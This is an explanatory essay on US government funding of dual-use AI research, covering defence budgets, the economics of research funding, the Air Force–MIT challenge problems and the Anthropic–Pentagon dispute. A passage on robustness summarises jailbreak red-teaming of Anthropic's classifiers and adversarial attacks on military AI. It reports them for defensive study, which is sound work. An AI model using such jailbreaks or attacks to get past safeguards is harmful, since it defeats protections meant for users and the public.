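# Government-funded dual-use AI research and the gap between academic research and deployment

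## What is dual-use AI research, and where does it get stuck?

Dual-use AI research is AI research whose results serve both civilian and military purposes. In the United States, the Department of Defense and civilian bodies such as the National Science Foundation fund it, and universities, government laboratories and companies carry it out. Supporters argue that the state has to fund work on some problems that matter to defence because companies will not. They also worry that even successful research may never become something that a pilot or a weather forecaster can use.

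In export control and biology, "dual-use" is often a warning that a civilian technology could be used to cause harm. People who run military-backed AI research use the term favourably. Gadepally, Angelides and colleagues (2022), in *Developing a Series of AI Challenges*, apply it to problems that matter to the public and are also relevant to national defence.

One of their examples is aircraft navigation by the Earth's magnetic field. Aircraft commonly find their position from satellite signals, which an adversary can jam. The magnetic field varies slightly in strength from place to place, and commercial and government surveyors have mapped these differences. An aircraft with a magnetometer, a sensor for magnetic field strength, can match its readings to the map and use the result to correct its inertial navigation system. That system works out position from the aircraft's own movements and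 drifts as small errors add up. Magnetic navigation needs no outside signal, works in any weather and is very difficult to jam. Air forces want this in wartime, and airlines could also use it where satellite signals fail.

AI is useful here because the aircraft is itself magnetic. The magnetometer measures the combined strength of several fields: the field from the Earth's core, the local variation shown on the map, the aircraft's own field, and small contributions from space weather and the time of day. Only the local variation helps with navigation, so the rest must be removed. A sensor on a boom behind the tail gives clean readings, but sensors in the cabin pick up noise from the aircraft. Gadepally and colleagues describe a public dataset of about 40 hours of flight around Ottawa in a Cessna survey aircraft that carried sensors in both places. Anyone can use it to train a model that turns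 the cabin readings into something close to the tail reading.

Few problems serve military and civilian purposes so evenly. The same programme has released a task on deforestation in the Amazon, whose military interest is less obvious, and another on recognising the manoeuvres of student Air Force pilots in a simulator, whose civilian interest is less obvious.

### How the Department of Defense budgets research

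The department sorts its research money into numbered "budget activities" that run roughly from idea to equipment. Researchers call basic research 6.1 and applied research 6.2, as does the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026).

Basic research seeks knowledge without a specific product in mind, such as how well a learning algorithm can separate overlapping signals. Applied research starts from a recognised practical need, such as finding an aircraft's position without satellites. Advanced technology development (6.3) pays for building and testing components, for instance by putting a magnetometer and a computer on a test aircraft. Advanced component development and prototypes (6.4) funds tests of nearly finished products in realistic conditions. The Army's budget for "assured positioning, navigation and timing", a need that magnetic navigation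 could help meet, falls under 6.4. Later budget activities cover developing complete systems and improving equipment already in service.

Universities do much of the early-stage research. The Air Force's main basic research programme funds academia, industry and government laboratories, according to *Defense Research Sciences*, an entry in HigherGov's commercial database of federal budgets. The Army has separate basic research budget lines for university research ($77.2 million in fiscal year 2026) and for university and industry centres ($72.4 million). Companies do more of the work as it gets closer to a finished system.

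The sums below come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the official list of research, development, test and evaluation programmes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since an executive order of September 2025. A US fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

| Budget activity | Who usually does the work | Enacted, FY2026 | Requested, FY2027 |
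|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1) | Universities, with government laboratories and some companies | $2.35 billion | $2.14 billion |
| Applied research (6.2) | Government laboratories, universities, companies | $7.16 billion | $6.09 billion |
| Advanced technology development (6.3) | Companies and government laboratories | $12.09 billion | $16.94 billion |
| Advanced component development and prototypes (6.4) | Mostly defence companies | $31.95 billion | $43.49 billion |

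The FY2026 column shows the latest full-year funding Congress has enacted. President Trump signed it into law on 3 February 2026, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026), a briefing from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Congress had not finished the FY2027 bills by the end of November. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that a stopgap law funds the government until 11 December. The FY2027 column therefore shows only the administration's April request, which would cut basic research by 9 percent and applied research by 15 percent, while increasing funding for prototypes by 36 percent.

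Both columns leave out one-off "mandatory" money, which Congress provides outside the annual bills. For FY2026 that money added $10.4 billion to prototypes and only $50 million to basic research.

The total for research, development, test and evaluation, $144.9 billion in FY2026, is a poor guide to research spending. Basic research was 1.6 percent of it, and much of the rest would not count as research and development under the government's own statistical definition. In *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics counts only $89.2 billion of the $141.4 billion for FY2025 as research and development.

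### What the AI figures count

AI has no budget activity of its own, so anyone counting AI spending has to pick it out of the others. The most careful public count comes from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research. NITRD separates "core" AI research from the "crosscut", its term for AI work inside projects whose main subject is something else. The table adds up the agency figures in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026).

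| Federal AI research, $ million | FY2024, actual | FY2025, estimate | FY2026, request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, core | 682 | 754 | 582 |
| Civilian agencies, core | 1,555 | 1,604 | 1,252 |
| Defence, crosscut | 124 | 101 | 54 |
| Civilian agencies, crosscut | 1,550 | 1,733 | 935 |
| Total | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

The FY2025 estimates are based on funding that Congress enacted. The FY2026 column shows the president's proposal, and final spending may differ. "Civilian" here means every agency outside the Department of Defense, including the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, which had $80 million of core AI research in FY2025.

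Defence pays for about a third of core AI research in FY2025 but only a fifth of the total once the crosscut is included, mainly because the National Institutes of Health report nearly $1 billion of AI work inside other programmes.

Budget lines for AI research can be small and short-lived. In FY2026 the Army had $17.0 million for basic research and $13.7 million for applied research in AI and machine learning. The FY2027 request has no money for either line, although the Army may have moved some of the work to other lines.

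Press reports often give totals many times larger, but these mostly cover other things. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) breaks down the $13.4 billion, of which $9.4 billion was for aerial drones. For FY2027, the government technology site MeriTalk gives a combined $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control. Of that, $46 billion is for what the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists as "sovereign AI infrastructure", largely computing centres and hardware.

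The same overview requests $53.6 billion for drones. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) describes this request, along with another $1 billion from the ordinary budget, as research and development money for the department's autonomous warfare group, which received $225.9 million in FY2026. Yet the overview's breakdown includes $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems and signalling demand to industry, and $13.5 billion for logistics.

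Congress may not provide most of this money either. The administration put the computing request and nearly all of the drone request into a $350 billion mandatory package, but CSIS reports that the House budget resolution allowed $60 billion for defence. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a bill that is not yet law, lists an additional $3 billion for the drone group.

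Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in American AI companies at $109.1 billion in 2024, about 28 times the widest federal count for FY2024. The two figures measure different things, because investors' money also pays for data centres, sales staff and running costs. The Stanford figure, now two years old, also leaves out what large technology companies spend from their own revenue.

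### Two gaps between research and use

Transition is the process by which a research result becomes a product on sale or a system in military service. Discussions of why it fails tend to treat two separate gaps as one.

One place research gets stuck is between a paper and a working prototype. A typical machine-learning paper shows that a method beats earlier methods on a fixed set of recorded data. For magnetic navigation, that could mean a model that cleans up the cabin readings from the Ottawa flights. A prototype has to do the same in the air, on a computer the aircraft can carry, and perhaps in a type of aircraft the model was not trained on. Building one takes engineers, test flights and new data, and a research group may have no money for any of them.

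The other gap lies between a prototype and a product on sale or a system in service. Even if the magnetic navigator works on a test aircraft, somebody still has to manufacture it, certify it as safe, train crews, and keep its maps and software up to date for years. Civilian use requires a company that expects enough customers, while military use usually requires a program of record, an acquisition with its own line in the multi-year budget that provides money to buy and maintain the system. Working prototypes can fail to get a program of record, often for budgeting or contracting reasons.

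"Valley of death" is the common name for the stage at which no one will pay to turn a promising result or prototype into something lasting. People use the term for both the gap between research and prototype and the gap between prototype and lasting use, although the two need different solutions. Better data may help a research team build a prototype, but an air force still needs money in its budget to maintain the system.

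### The argument of 2022

The Department of the Air Force and MIT set up their joint AI Accelerator in 2019. Its teams come from the MIT campus, the Air Force and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre that MIT runs. According to *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025), the accelerator aims to make fundamental advances in AI that strengthen the country in both the defence and civilian sectors.

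By 2022 the Accelerator had developed nearly a dozen public challenge problems, which are openly published tasks that anyone may try to solve. Each comes with a dataset, a scoring rule and a baseline, which is a reference solution to compare entries against. The magnetic navigation task is one of them. Gadepally and colleagues make three claims about why the Air Force should fund these challenges.

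1. Industry will not fund some problems that matter to defence. They describe the Accelerator's problems as "unlikely to be funded by investment-backed technology companies". Their reason has to do with timing: until someone has matured and proved a new machine-learning capability, it holds too little commercial promise, and industry leaves the need unmet. They cite the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that Congress created to advise on AI and defence.

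2. Public challenges speed the passage from research to use. A challenge puts expensive, carefully prepared data in front of researchers who could not have collected it, and shows them that somebody wants a solution. As they apply their methods to a real problem, basic research moves in applied directions, which can in turn lead to commercial products and military capabilities.

3. Most algorithms in use came from federally funded institutions. The figure is 82 percent, for nonprofits and universities together. Gadepally and colleagues take it from the same commission's report and introduce it with the words "by some measures".

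The first claim supports public funding in general, which could take the form of ordinary research grants. The case for challenges in particular rests mostly on the second claim. Gadepally and colleagues also infer the need for challenges directly from the 82 percent figure, though that figure is more relevant to whether publicly supported institutions produce algorithms that people go on to use. Their argument covers both gaps, since they expect work on real problems to speed "commercialization and operational integration" as well as applied research.

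## Why would companies leave defence-relevant AI problems unfunded, and do they?

Economists linked to the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, developed the standard argument for public research funding around 1960. Richard Nelson made it for basic research in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), and Kenneth Arrow made a similar case for invention generally in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Their argument implies that companies will turn down some research that is worth far more than it costs. The AI Accelerator's first claim depends on this being true of the particular problems it chose, but companies have funded several of them.

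### What a company can capture

A company compares the cost of a project with the income it expects. For society as a whole, the right comparison is between the same cost and everything the result is worth to anyone. Appropriability is the share of that total value that the inventor can capture as income. In simplified form, with C for the cost, p for the chance of success, V for the total value of a success and a for appropriability:

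- a company invests if p × a × V > C
- the research is worth doing if p × V > C

Because a is nearly always below 1, some research passes the second test but fails the first. The value the company cannot capture, which economists call a spillover, goes to people or firms that did not pay for the research.

Arrow expects a low a mainly because research produces information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Any product built on the information reveals some of it to rivals, and staff who change jobs take more of it with them.

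Patents solve only part of this problem. Arrow imagines an inventor who discovers that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might make users of that metal pay, but a second inventor may use the finding to decide to test chemically related metals. A law that charged everyone who built on the discovery would have to be impossibly complex. Basic research is the hardest to charge for because only other researchers use it. A company can profit from it mainly by keeping it from rivals, which slows everyone else's research.

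Risk is another obstacle to funding research. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but a company can hardly insure itself against a failed project, because insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. A large corporation can act as its own insurer by running many small projects. Arrow thought this an imperfect solution, but it is a fair description of how Google or Microsoft can afford speculative AI research that a small firm could not.

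Once a result exists, sharing it costs almost nothing, so the best price for encouraging its use is close to zero. But nobody has a commercial reason to produce it at that price. A company that charges for its result or keeps it secret leaves it underused. Arrow concluded that government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, has to finance research. He could not say how much it should spend, beyond suggesting that it watch the returns on past research and adjust.

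The British biochemist Terence Kealey disagreed in the 1990s, arguing that industry and philanthropy would pay for the research a country needs. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, replied that public and private funding serve different purposes. For instance, private firms develop nearly all modern medicines, but they rely heavily on publicly funded biomedical research.

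Nelson later came to think his original argument was too simple. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) points out that in much research, the people involved did not even imagine the path that events took, so they could not have put a probability on it. The p in the formulas is therefore a convenience, especially for early research. He also notes that much of what people call basic research starts from practical puzzles, and he places computer science among the fields where researchers seek deep understanding with particular problems in mind. The line between research that industry will fund and research that it will not is therefore less sharp than the labels "basic" and "applied" suggest.

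### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that research on a new navigation method costs $20 million and has a 25 percent chance of success. If it works, it is worth $300 million to the armed forces, and the company that developed it can capture 15 percent of that. Now suppose the method also has a civilian use worth $400 million, of which the company can capture 20 percent.

| Invented figures, $ million | Military use only | Military and civilian use |
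|---|---|---|
| Cost of the research | 20 | 20 |
| Total value if it works | 300 | 700 |
| Value the company captures if it works | 45 | 125 |
| Company's expected income | 11.25 | 31.25 |
| Expected value to everyone | 75 | 175 |
| Company's decision | Declines | Invests |

If the only use is military, the company expects $11.25 million for an outlay of $20 million and declines, although the country would expect to gain $75 million. A civilian market of $400 million reverses the decision, as would any civilian market above $175 million at the same 20 percent share.

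The more useful dual-use research is to civilians, the stronger the case that it benefits the public, but the weaker the case that companies would leave it unfunded. A programme that looks for problems with both civilian and defence uses will therefore tend to pick ones that companies also find attractive. This is a difficulty for anyone who argues for dual-use research on the ground that industry will not pay for it.

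The civilian market reduces the gap but doesn't close it. The company would still decline a more ambitious version of the project costing $40 million, even though its expected value of $175 million would make it worth doing. Delay can also make the original project unprofitable. If the income arrives five years later and investors want 10 percent a year, the $31.25 million is worth only $19.4 million today, slightly less than the research costs.

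A government that wants the military-only project to go ahead can change the company's decision in several ways. It can pay $8.75 million of the cost. It can promise to buy on better terms, so that success brings the company $80 million instead of $45 million. Or it can pay for enough early research to raise the chance of success from 25 percent to about 45 percent, after which the company will take over.

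The last of these is closest to Gadepally and colleagues' point about unproven capabilities. Their version of the argument is mostly about p, while Arrow's is mostly about a. If the problem is a low chance of success, public money is needed only for a while. A company entering the field later could then mean that the programme worked, but it could equally mean that the company would have entered anyway.

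### A customer with no rivals

Military work changes most of the quantities in the example. A company often has only one possible buyer, which can press for a low price after the company has spent its money, and export rules may stop the company from selling elsewhere. Both lower the share the company captures. Orders are small by civilian standards and may be cut in the next budget, which lowers the value of success.

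Data access and testing make defence problems more expensive to work on. A company cannot train a model on flight or sensor data it is not allowed to see. Even in the Accelerator, where the Air Force was a partner, teams had to work closely with Air Force lawyers to release data. Gadepally and colleagues describe special agreements for the pilot-training data, which were too sensitive for unrestricted release. Testing a navigation system also requires flying aircraft, whereas a company can test a chatbot on a server.

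Yet a single buyer also weakens the analogy with Arrow's argument. Spillovers are a problem because thousands of people benefit from a discovery and nobody can collect from them. A purely military technology has one main beneficiary, which has the budget to pay for it. If companies capture only 15 percent of the value, this is partly because of how the Department of Defense chooses to buy. It could offer a bigger reward or pay for the research directly.

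Governments have long paid companies directly for military research. Arrow describes the "cost-plus" contract, under which the military pays whatever the work costs plus a fee, usually fixed in advance. The government takes on the risk because it can bear it better than a company, and it can then choose suppliers for their skill. But a supplier whose costs are covered has less reason to control them. Under such contracts, companies carry out a great deal of military research without funding it, so assessing the Accelerator's first claim means looking at who pays for research rather than who does it.

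Companies have paid for military development in the past. Charles Hitch, a RAND economist whose comment accompanies Arrow's paper, recalled that before the Second World War the Army Air Corps announced in general terms what combat aircraft it wanted, and each competing company built one to three prototypes with its own money. The winner of the flying trials got a production contract, and the others lost the money they had spent. By about 1960, developing a new vehicle cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion, and the Air Force chose among drawings and reimbursed most of the cost. Hitch thought the newer system served the Air Force badly because companies promised too much at the design stage and competition ended once the Air Force had picked a winner.

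Arrow's comparison of monopoly and competition gives another reason to doubt that established suppliers will fill the gap. If an invention cuts the cost of making a product from $100 to $90, and a competitive industry sells 1,000 units, the inventor can charge a royalty of up to $10 a unit and earn $10,000. A monopolist restricts sales to keep the price up, so if it would sell 600 units after the invention, it gains at most $6,000. For more radical inventions, the monopolist's disadvantage is that it gives up the profit it was already making on the old product. A firm that holds the only contract for an existing navigation system is in a similar position. Arrow's one concession to the monopolist is that it may find it easier to keep an invention to itself.

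### The commission's list

The Accelerator team cites the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to support its claim about industry. *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of the commission's 2021 final report, lists research areas that matter for future security and growth "but may not receive significant private-sector investment".

| Research area | What the commission wanted |
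|---|---|
| New directions in machine learning | Learning with little or no labelled data; combining data-driven methods with explicit models |
| Testing and evaluation, verification and validation | Ways to predict and control a system's behaviour, including in unfamiliar settings and when several systems interact |
| Robust and resilient machine learning | Methods that withstand bad conditions and deliberate attack |
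| Complex multi-agent scenarios | Understanding how groups of AI systems interact, with game theory among the tools |
| Modelling, simulation and design | Simulations that produce training data; AI as a design tool in science |
| Advanced scene understanding | Combining several kinds of sensor into one picture |
| Personal privacy | Training on data without exposing the people in it |
| Risk assessment | Standard measures of how auditable, explainable and reliable a system is |
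| Human-AI teaming | Smooth handovers between people and machines; better understanding of speech and intention |
| Autonomous systems | Pursuing goals with little supervision in unpredictable surroundings |
| More general AI | Common sense, causal understanding and carrying skills from one task to another |

The commission gave no spending figures for these areas, so the list is a judgement about where money might run short. The list also appears under a recommendation on non-defence AI research, for which the commission wanted annual federal funding to reach $32 billion by fiscal year 2026. By NITRD's count, civilian agencies spent about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, even including AI work inside other projects.

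Some of the entries are now out of date. More general AI is the central business of the best-funded AI companies, which also compete to sell agents, programs that pursue goals with little supervision. Speech understanding is an ordinary consumer feature. It is harder to say whether companies neglect testing, robustness and multi-agent behaviour, because they work on all three for their own products, but in conditions that may have little in common with a battlefield.

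### General-purpose models

The largest commercial AI effort gets little of its money from defence. In July 2025 the Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "frontier" companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The companies were to develop agents for military and office work. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) calls this a "commercial-first approach".

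A ceiling is only the most that the department may spend. The Department of War's contract notice values OpenAI's agreement at $200 million, but the department committed $1,999,998 at the start, from its research and development budget. HigherGov lists the same agreement at up to $1,999,999 over two years. Even if the department had spent up to all four ceilings, the $800 million total would have been less than 1 percent of the private investment that Stanford University counted in American AI companies in 2024.

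The money was meant for adapting existing models. OpenAI describes its pilot as prototypes for administration: helping service members and their families get health care, examining data on programmes and purchases, and supporting cyber defence. The official notice is broader and also mentions "warfighting".

By May 2026 the department had agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). More than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, in the platform's first five months. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that much of the work these tools could ease is filling out forms and formatting talking points. She described the aim as giving staff the capabilities civilians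 already have.

For general-purpose AI, then, industry pays for the research and the product, and the department pays for adaptation and use. This matches the right-hand column of the worked example, but on a much larger scale. The civilian market is so large that military value hardly affects companies' decisions to invest.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Private funding created a different problem, over how the military may use a product it did not pay to invent. At first, Anthropic's Claude was the only one of these companies' models used on the department's classified networks, through a partnership with the software company Palantir. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which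 draws on a later court opinion.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and on 26 February the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, a label that DefenseScoop says is usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

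Anthropic sued, and the courts have split. Hegseth had relied on two laws, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. The ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) stressed in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

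On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority found the decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably grant it.

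None of this supports the claim that industry leaves defence problems unfunded. Investors and customers had already paid for the research behind Claude, and the military was using the result. The disagreement was about which uses to permit. Other suppliers agreed to the department's standard of "any lawful use", according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told CNBC that it had been irresponsible to rely on a single partner.

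The episode suggests another argument for public research money, one that is not in the 2022 paper. Whoever funds a technology's development has more say over its use, while a government that buys from companies has to bargain for terms. The strength of this argument is doubtful. Any army, including a hostile one, can use results that universities publish openly, and the department's whole basic research budget of $2.35 billion is small compared with what the frontier companies spend. The department got what it wanted sooner by having several suppliers.

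### Defence start-ups

Private investors also back companies whose main customer is the military. Anduril, an American maker of drones and their control software, announced in June 2025 that it had raised $2.5 billion at a valuation of $30.5 billion. Germany's Helsing, which makes military AI software and drones, raised €600 million the same month. Shield AI, whose software flies aircraft without satellite navigation or a remote pilot, had raised $240 million in March.

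Anduril's approach is close to the one Hitch remembered. The company develops much of its equipment with investors' money and then offers it to governments finished, so it bears the loss if nobody buys. In terms of the worked example, its investors must think either that the military market is far larger than it used to be or that a supplier can now capture more of it. The administration's drone request for fiscal year 2027 gives them some reason to think so, if Congress funds it.

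This private spending on defence problems shows that "industry will not pay" is too strong as a general statement. The money goes mostly to products and the applied research they need. A start-up whose investors want a return has little reason to pay for a general theory of how groups of drones behave, or to publish its flight data for competitors to use. The investment also depends on a single government's buying plans. If orders fail to appear, the private research will probably shrink.

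### The Accelerator's own problems

The fairest test of the 2022 claim is the set of problems Gadepally and colleagues applied it to, and companies were already working on several of them.

One Accelerator weather dataset combines satellite images, radar and lightning records of more than 10,000 storms. Its main task is "nowcasting", or forecasting roughly the next two hours. As evidence that deep learning can do this, Gadepally and colleagues cite a 2021 article in *Nature*, *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar*. Most of its authors worked at DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, with partners that included Britain's national weather service. A technology company had therefore paid for research on the problem at least a year before the Accelerator team said such problems were unlikely to attract company money.

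Companies then moved on to global forecasts. In 2023 Huawei published Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind published GraphCast. GraphCast forecasts the weather up to ten days ahead, and it beat the leading conventional model of its kind on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures.

Industry plainly pays for this research, but not for most of the data. Both of these models were trained on about four decades of past weather that the government-funded European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had reconstructed from observations. The Accelerator's storm dataset likewise comes from American government satellites and radars. Weather fits the reviewer's reply to Kealey well, because the private research is impressive but would hardly exist without public observations.

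**Data centres.** In another challenge, researchers try to use AI to classify computing jobs, improve scheduling and cut energy use in large computing centres. Companies that own such centres have an obvious reason to solve these problems themselves. DeepMind reported in 2016 that machine learning had cut the energy Google used to cool its data centres by up to 40 percent.

The first claim fails here if it is about the subject of the research, but it is stronger if it is about openness. A company that saves money on electricity captures nearly all of the benefit without telling anyone how its machines behave, and publishing the records would mostly help its competitors. Arrow's point about underused information applies directly, because companies did the research but outsiders could not build on the data behind it. The Accelerator, by contrast, released more than 2.1 terabytes of monitoring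 records from an MIT computing system.

The history of magnetic navigation fits the 2022 argument better. Removing an aircraft's own magnetic field is an old problem, and the Accelerator team traces one technique to a 1955 patent. The modern version owes much to Aaron Canciani and John Raquet, who published *Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation* in 2017 while working at the Air Force's graduate school. Public money therefore paid for the idea's early stages.

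Companies later entered the field. SandboxAQ, which Alphabet spun off in 2022, sells a magnetic navigation system called AQNav. The Air Force gave the company a research contract in early 2023 and flew the system on a transport aircraft that year. Acubed, a research centre of the aircraft maker Airbus, has since tested it for more than 150 flight hours. The Australian company Q-CTRL reported successful flight trials of a rival system in April 2025 and that August announced contracts worth $24.4 million from DARPA, the Department of Defense's agency for high-risk research.

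Private investors now pay for the product and share the cost of the applied research with governments. A civilian market helps explain their interest, since jamming near war zones has become a regular problem for airlines. Public research came first and companies later, which is roughly the sequence the Accelerator team describes. This doesn't show that a public challenge brought the companies in, because military research contracts and the spread of jamming would also have attracted them.

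Recognising student pilots' manoeuvres in flight simulator records looks much less commercial. The Air Force runs the training programme, owns the records and would be the main customer for a solution. When the 2022 paper appeared, experts had sorted some of the recordings by hand into usable and faulty. Gadepally and colleagues report that no verified answers existed for the two harder tasks, naming the manoeuvre and grading how well the student flew it. Before starting on those, a company would have had to get access to the data and pay instructors to label it. Civilian flight schools might buy something similar, but industry has little reason to fund either the research or the product for the Air Force's own version.

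### Robustness and testing

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when conditions are bad or when someone is trying to make it fail. Since the commission put robustness on its list, AI companies have gained strong commercial reasons to care about it. A chatbot that users can trick into giving dangerous instructions is a legal and commercial problem for its maker.

Anthropic's work on "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, is a good example. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues describe two filters, one for the model's inputs and one for its outputs. The company offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a method to defeat an early version across a whole set of forbidden questions. More than 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none fully succeeded. A later version, which refused fewer harmless requests, cut the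 success rate of 10,000 automatically generated attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

Industry does fund robustness research and publishes some of it, but it studies the attacks that its own customers and critics are likely to try. A military adversary may instead paint a vehicle so that a recognition model misses it, or feed false signals to a sensor, and the operator may lose contact with the system at the same time. DARPA runs the SABER programme to develop ways of attacking and testing military AI under such conditions, which suggests that the Department of Defense does not expect commercial testing to cover them.

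Evaluation is divided in the same way. Companies test their models before release because customers and regulators expect it, but companies have less reason to find out how a model behaves inside a particular weapon or command system, which they may never see.

The Anthropic case shows how much depends on this kind of knowledge. According to Reuters, the company holds that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court majority, took seriously the opposite danger, that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Both are predictions about how a model would behave in combat. Good tests under realistic military conditions could have informed either prediction, but a company that refuses a particular use has no commercial reason to run them.

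### What still looks unfunded

Companies pay for some research under most of the commission's headings but leave certain kinds of work under those headings undone.

Shared data is the clearest case. Flight recordings like those from Ottawa, or months of records from a working computing centre, are costly to collect and useful to many research groups. A company that pays for such data gains most by keeping it to itself. Nelson argues more generally that technology advances fastest when many people with competing ideas can work from the same science, and that private control shuts some of them out.

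Testing under military conditions is another problem companies may leave unfunded. It needs restricted data, expensive trials and people whose job is to attack the system, and the results may embarrass the company that sells it. Multi-agent systems, which concern the commission, pose a similar testing problem. A drone maker can test its own product, but unexpected behaviour may appear only when several suppliers' systems operate together, and no single supplier has a strong reason to pay for that test.

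The same gap includes how people use AI. Kahn told DefenseScoop that the department's next step should be to train users to avoid automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Companies can write general guidance, but they cannot easily study how a tired intelligence analyst uses a model on a classified network.

Other problems have a real use but few paying customers. Some, such as grading student pilots, matter mainly to one organisation. Others, such as the Accelerator's task on deforestation in the Amazon, matter to many people who will never pay a developer. The deforestation task is closer to Arrow's original case than any task involving weapons.

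These gaps justify public money for some defence-relevant AI work, on narrower grounds than the Accelerator team gave in 2022. They also need different kinds of spending. The Air Force can commission a pilot-grading system by ordinary contract, and much military testing has to stay secret. An open competition suits problems where the government can release the data and many outside groups might contribute.

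## How does a public challenge problem move research toward use?

Gadepally and colleagues claim that public challenges help research reach use faster. Magnetic navigation is a good test of this claim because its history runs from a dataset released in 2020 to military flight trials in 2026.

### Making a challenge

Challenge organisers must first find a problem that outsiders can solve from data. "Name the manoeuvre in this recording" can be scored, whereas "help student pilots learn faster" is too vague. Gadepally and colleagues advise holding early workshops with the relevant scientific community so that the problem is interesting, the scoring rule is relevant and the baseline reflects the best current methods.

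"User community" here means the researchers who will work on the challenge, not the pilots or instructors who might eventually use a solution. Organisers need to hear from both groups, because researchers know what they can probably solve and pilots know what would help them.

Collecting and cleaning the data often takes the most work. *AI Enabled Maneuver Identification via the Maneuver ID Challenge* (Samuel, LaRosa and colleagues, 2022) describes recordings from virtual-reality simulators, made during real pilot training at an Air Force base in Texas. Nobody had noted who was flying, which manoeuvres they attempted, or whether they were in a formal lesson or just playing. In some recordings the aircraft jumps instantly across the sky, which can happen when someone repositions it to repeat an exercise.

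The team removed duplicates, worked out what each column measured, converted the units and moved every flight to the same starting point. Two non-pilots then sorted recordings into physically possible and impossible flights, and pilots spot-checked the result.

Legal and security review comes next, and it is slow in most organisations. Gadepally and colleagues recommend involving lawyers and contracting staff from the start and agreeing on a process that also covers later updates. Every Accelerator project goes through a security review. A project that recorded eye movements and heart signals from people in a flight simulator also needed approval from ethics boards at MIT and the Air Force.

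An officer at the Accelerator worked with Air Force lawyers on a new licence for the magnetic navigation data, according to Defense One's *The Air Force's Latest GPS Alternative* (2020). Users could accept it with a click instead of signing the kind of contract the military uses with defence companies. They had to use the data for research and report their results to the AI community. Those terms suit a university, but a company hoping to build a product from the data would have had to check whether the licence allowed it.

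For the more sensitive pilot-training data, the Accelerator wrote a template data use agreement that any dataset owner could adapt. Researchers sign it before they download the recordings, confirming that their research is legitimate and promising not to undo the anonymisation.

Cleaning data and building a baseline also take a lot of computing power. The Accelerator's teams did this work on MIT's SuperCloud system and then moved most of the challenges to public or private cloud services. They made many small choices about file formats and software versions, any of which could stop an outsider from reproducing a result. Gadepally and colleagues therefore advise making these choices deliberately and writing them down.

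The magnetic navigation team packaged its software so that one command starts it. However, the online guide *Tolles-Lawson Model-based Aeromagnetic Compensation* (2024) notes that the team's dataset exists in two versions, with the same measurements but different file names and ordering.

Organisers also have to decide how to receive entries. Some publish the files and ask entrants to send in their code. Prothmann and colleagues describe a 2024 challenge on satellite behaviour in which entrants uploaded code to an online competition platform. The organisers of another challenge, about searching a simulated building, lent out workstations and held office hours.

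The first teams to enter a challenge usually find faults in it. Early teams on the pilot-training task found impossible speeds, sudden jumps and long periods of taxiing in recordings that the organisers had marked as good. One team also began building a website where pilots could add the missing manoeuvre labels.

### From open data to lasting use

The path that Gadepally and colleagues have in mind has four steps.

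1. Open data attracts entries. Researchers need permission to use the data, enough computing power and a reason to take part, such as a prize, a publication or data they could not get elsewhere.
2. Entries produce better methods. This happens only if the scoring rule rewards what the application needs.
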